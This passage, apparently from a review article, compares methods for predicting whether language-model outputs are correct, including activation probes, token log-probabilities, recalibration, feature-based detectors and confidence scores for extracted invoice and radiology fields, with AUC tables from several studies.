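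The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two methods can't have been tested on the same calls. For Llama, the agreement figures imply that about 24% of calls were wrong, while 43% were wrong in the probe's results. The probe's main advantage is that it needs no extra runs. Healy and colleagues did not test log-probabilities. They report an AUC only for Qwen on shopping calculations, where ten ways of summarising the activations all scored between 0.716 and 0.721.

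### What probes share with feature-based detectors

Probes and feature-based detectors learn from labelled outputs, so both can pick up patterns that hold only for the training tasks. The main difference is that a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a developer who changes models has to train a new one. A feature-based detector can work on another model's output, though often with a lower AUC.

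A detector can also combine the two approaches. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) converted the activations at each layer of three Llama models into text and measured how similar that text was to the final call. A call that emerges only in the last few layers may be less reliable. A classifier then combined these similarities with the product of the probabilities of all tokens except formatting tokens.

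The evaluation measured how useful the result was for deciding whether to run a call. A correct call has a value of 1, a wrong call −c, and doing nothing 0. If a call has probability p of being correct, running it has an average value of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). When c is 9, the threshold is 0.9. The table gives the average value per request over all thresholds, which is not an AUC in the sense used elsewhere. The detector is the random-forest version.

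| Model | Raw probability | Recalibrated probability | Detector, familiar tools | Detector, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | 0.110–0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.127 | 0.060–0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.458 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

Recalibration alone produced most of the improvement. The detector added more on familiar tools, but on unseen tools it beat the recalibrated probability for only one of the three models. SQL detectors also lost much of their advantage on unseen databases.

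### Confidence in extracted fields

Companies also use language models to turn invoices, contracts and medical reports into records with named fields. When a record has many fields, even a small error rate per field can leave many records with at least one error. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, had GPT-5 extract up to 56 kinds of personal information from texts. It got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right, so a reviewer needs to know which fields to check.

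Goh and Mueller tested log-probabilities only on whole records. They call the average log-probability "inconsistently effective" because its AUC varied widely between models. Their method, which combines five calls to a model judge, had the highest AUC for every model and dataset. Both work for Cleanlab, the company that developed the method. They also found many errors in the reference answers of every public extraction benchmark they examined, such as an exam date labelled as a date of birth, so AUCs measured on such benchmarks may be unreliable.

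*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for single fields. GPT-4o processed each invoice twice, once to fill in a given list of fields and once to list whatever values it found. Kumar trained classifiers on 1,072 fields and tested them on another 267. Of the test fields, 73% were correct.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.705 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 |
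| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier, log-probabilities and entropies | 0.880 |
| Classifier, quality of the text recognition | 0.896 |
| Classifier, all 40 features | 0.928 |

The increase from 0.705 to 0.880 is far too large to be due to chance, and the classifier achieved it without any information about the scanned page. But it also received the type of field and the token probabilities from the second pass, so some of the gain may come from knowing that dates, say, are wrong less often than addresses.

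Kumar argues that unreadable documents cause most errors, partly because the text-recognition features had an AUC 0.016 higher than the token probabilities. That gap is smaller than the standard error of either AUC, about 0.02. The full classifier still had an AUC of 0.858 on shop receipts, a kind of document absent from its training data. This drop is smaller than the usual drop for SQL detectors on new databases, but the paper gives no log-probability result for the receipts.

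One of the paper's headline figures, 99.1% accuracy after sending the least certain 20% of fields to a person, can't be right. About 27% of all fields were wrong. Even if every field sent to a person was one of these, about 7% of all fields would still be wrong and accepted, so accuracy on the accepted fields could not exceed about 92%.

### Fields with few valid values

Token probabilities should predict correctness better for a field with only a few valid values than for SQL. Each value has one spelling, so the probability isn't split among equivalent strings, and there are few routine tokens whose high probabilities would offset a low one. Constrained decoding could still hide the model's uncertainty if none of the permitted values fits.

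The best evidence on such fields comes from *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B extracted the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery, on a six-step scale from 0% to 100%. Radiologists disagreed with 110 of its 1,077 answers, nearly always by one step.

| Score | AUC |
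|---|---|
| Margin between the two most likely tokens, at the least certain position | 0.580 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.727 |
| Classifier: extracted value, calcium score and artery | 0.805 |
| The same classifier with perplexity | 0.819 |
| The same classifier with the margin | 0.862 |

The margin was the weakest score by itself but the most useful addition to the classifier, raising its AUC by 0.057 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.087). This is likely because margins differ between the six values for reasons unrelated to errors, and the classifier, which also receives the extracted value, can correct for those differences. Log-probability might likewise have helped Hasson and Guo's SQL detector, even though log-probability's own AUC was near chance.

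The token-probability scores can help to detect values that the model extracted incorrectly from a report, but not errors in the report itself. When the researchers compared the extracted values with a later, more accurate examination of the same arteries, the margin had an AUC of 0.519 and perplexity 0.479, both close to chance.

AUC can also vary widely between fields of the same document. Alzaid, Pergola and colleagues (2024), in *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence*, had GPT-4 extract each field of a cancer report 20 times and check the result ten times, and combined the answers into one confidence score. On 240 reports, the score's AUC was 0.93 for lymph node status, which has few possible values, and 0.66 for the number of affected nodes. The difference fits the idea that short fields are easier, but the score didn't use token probabilities.

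The evidence on short fields is limited. For artery narrowing, perplexity scored 0.784, above most results for average log-probability on SQL, while the margin scored 0.580, well below them. Both results come from one model at one hospital. No study here compares short and long fields using the same model and token-probability score.
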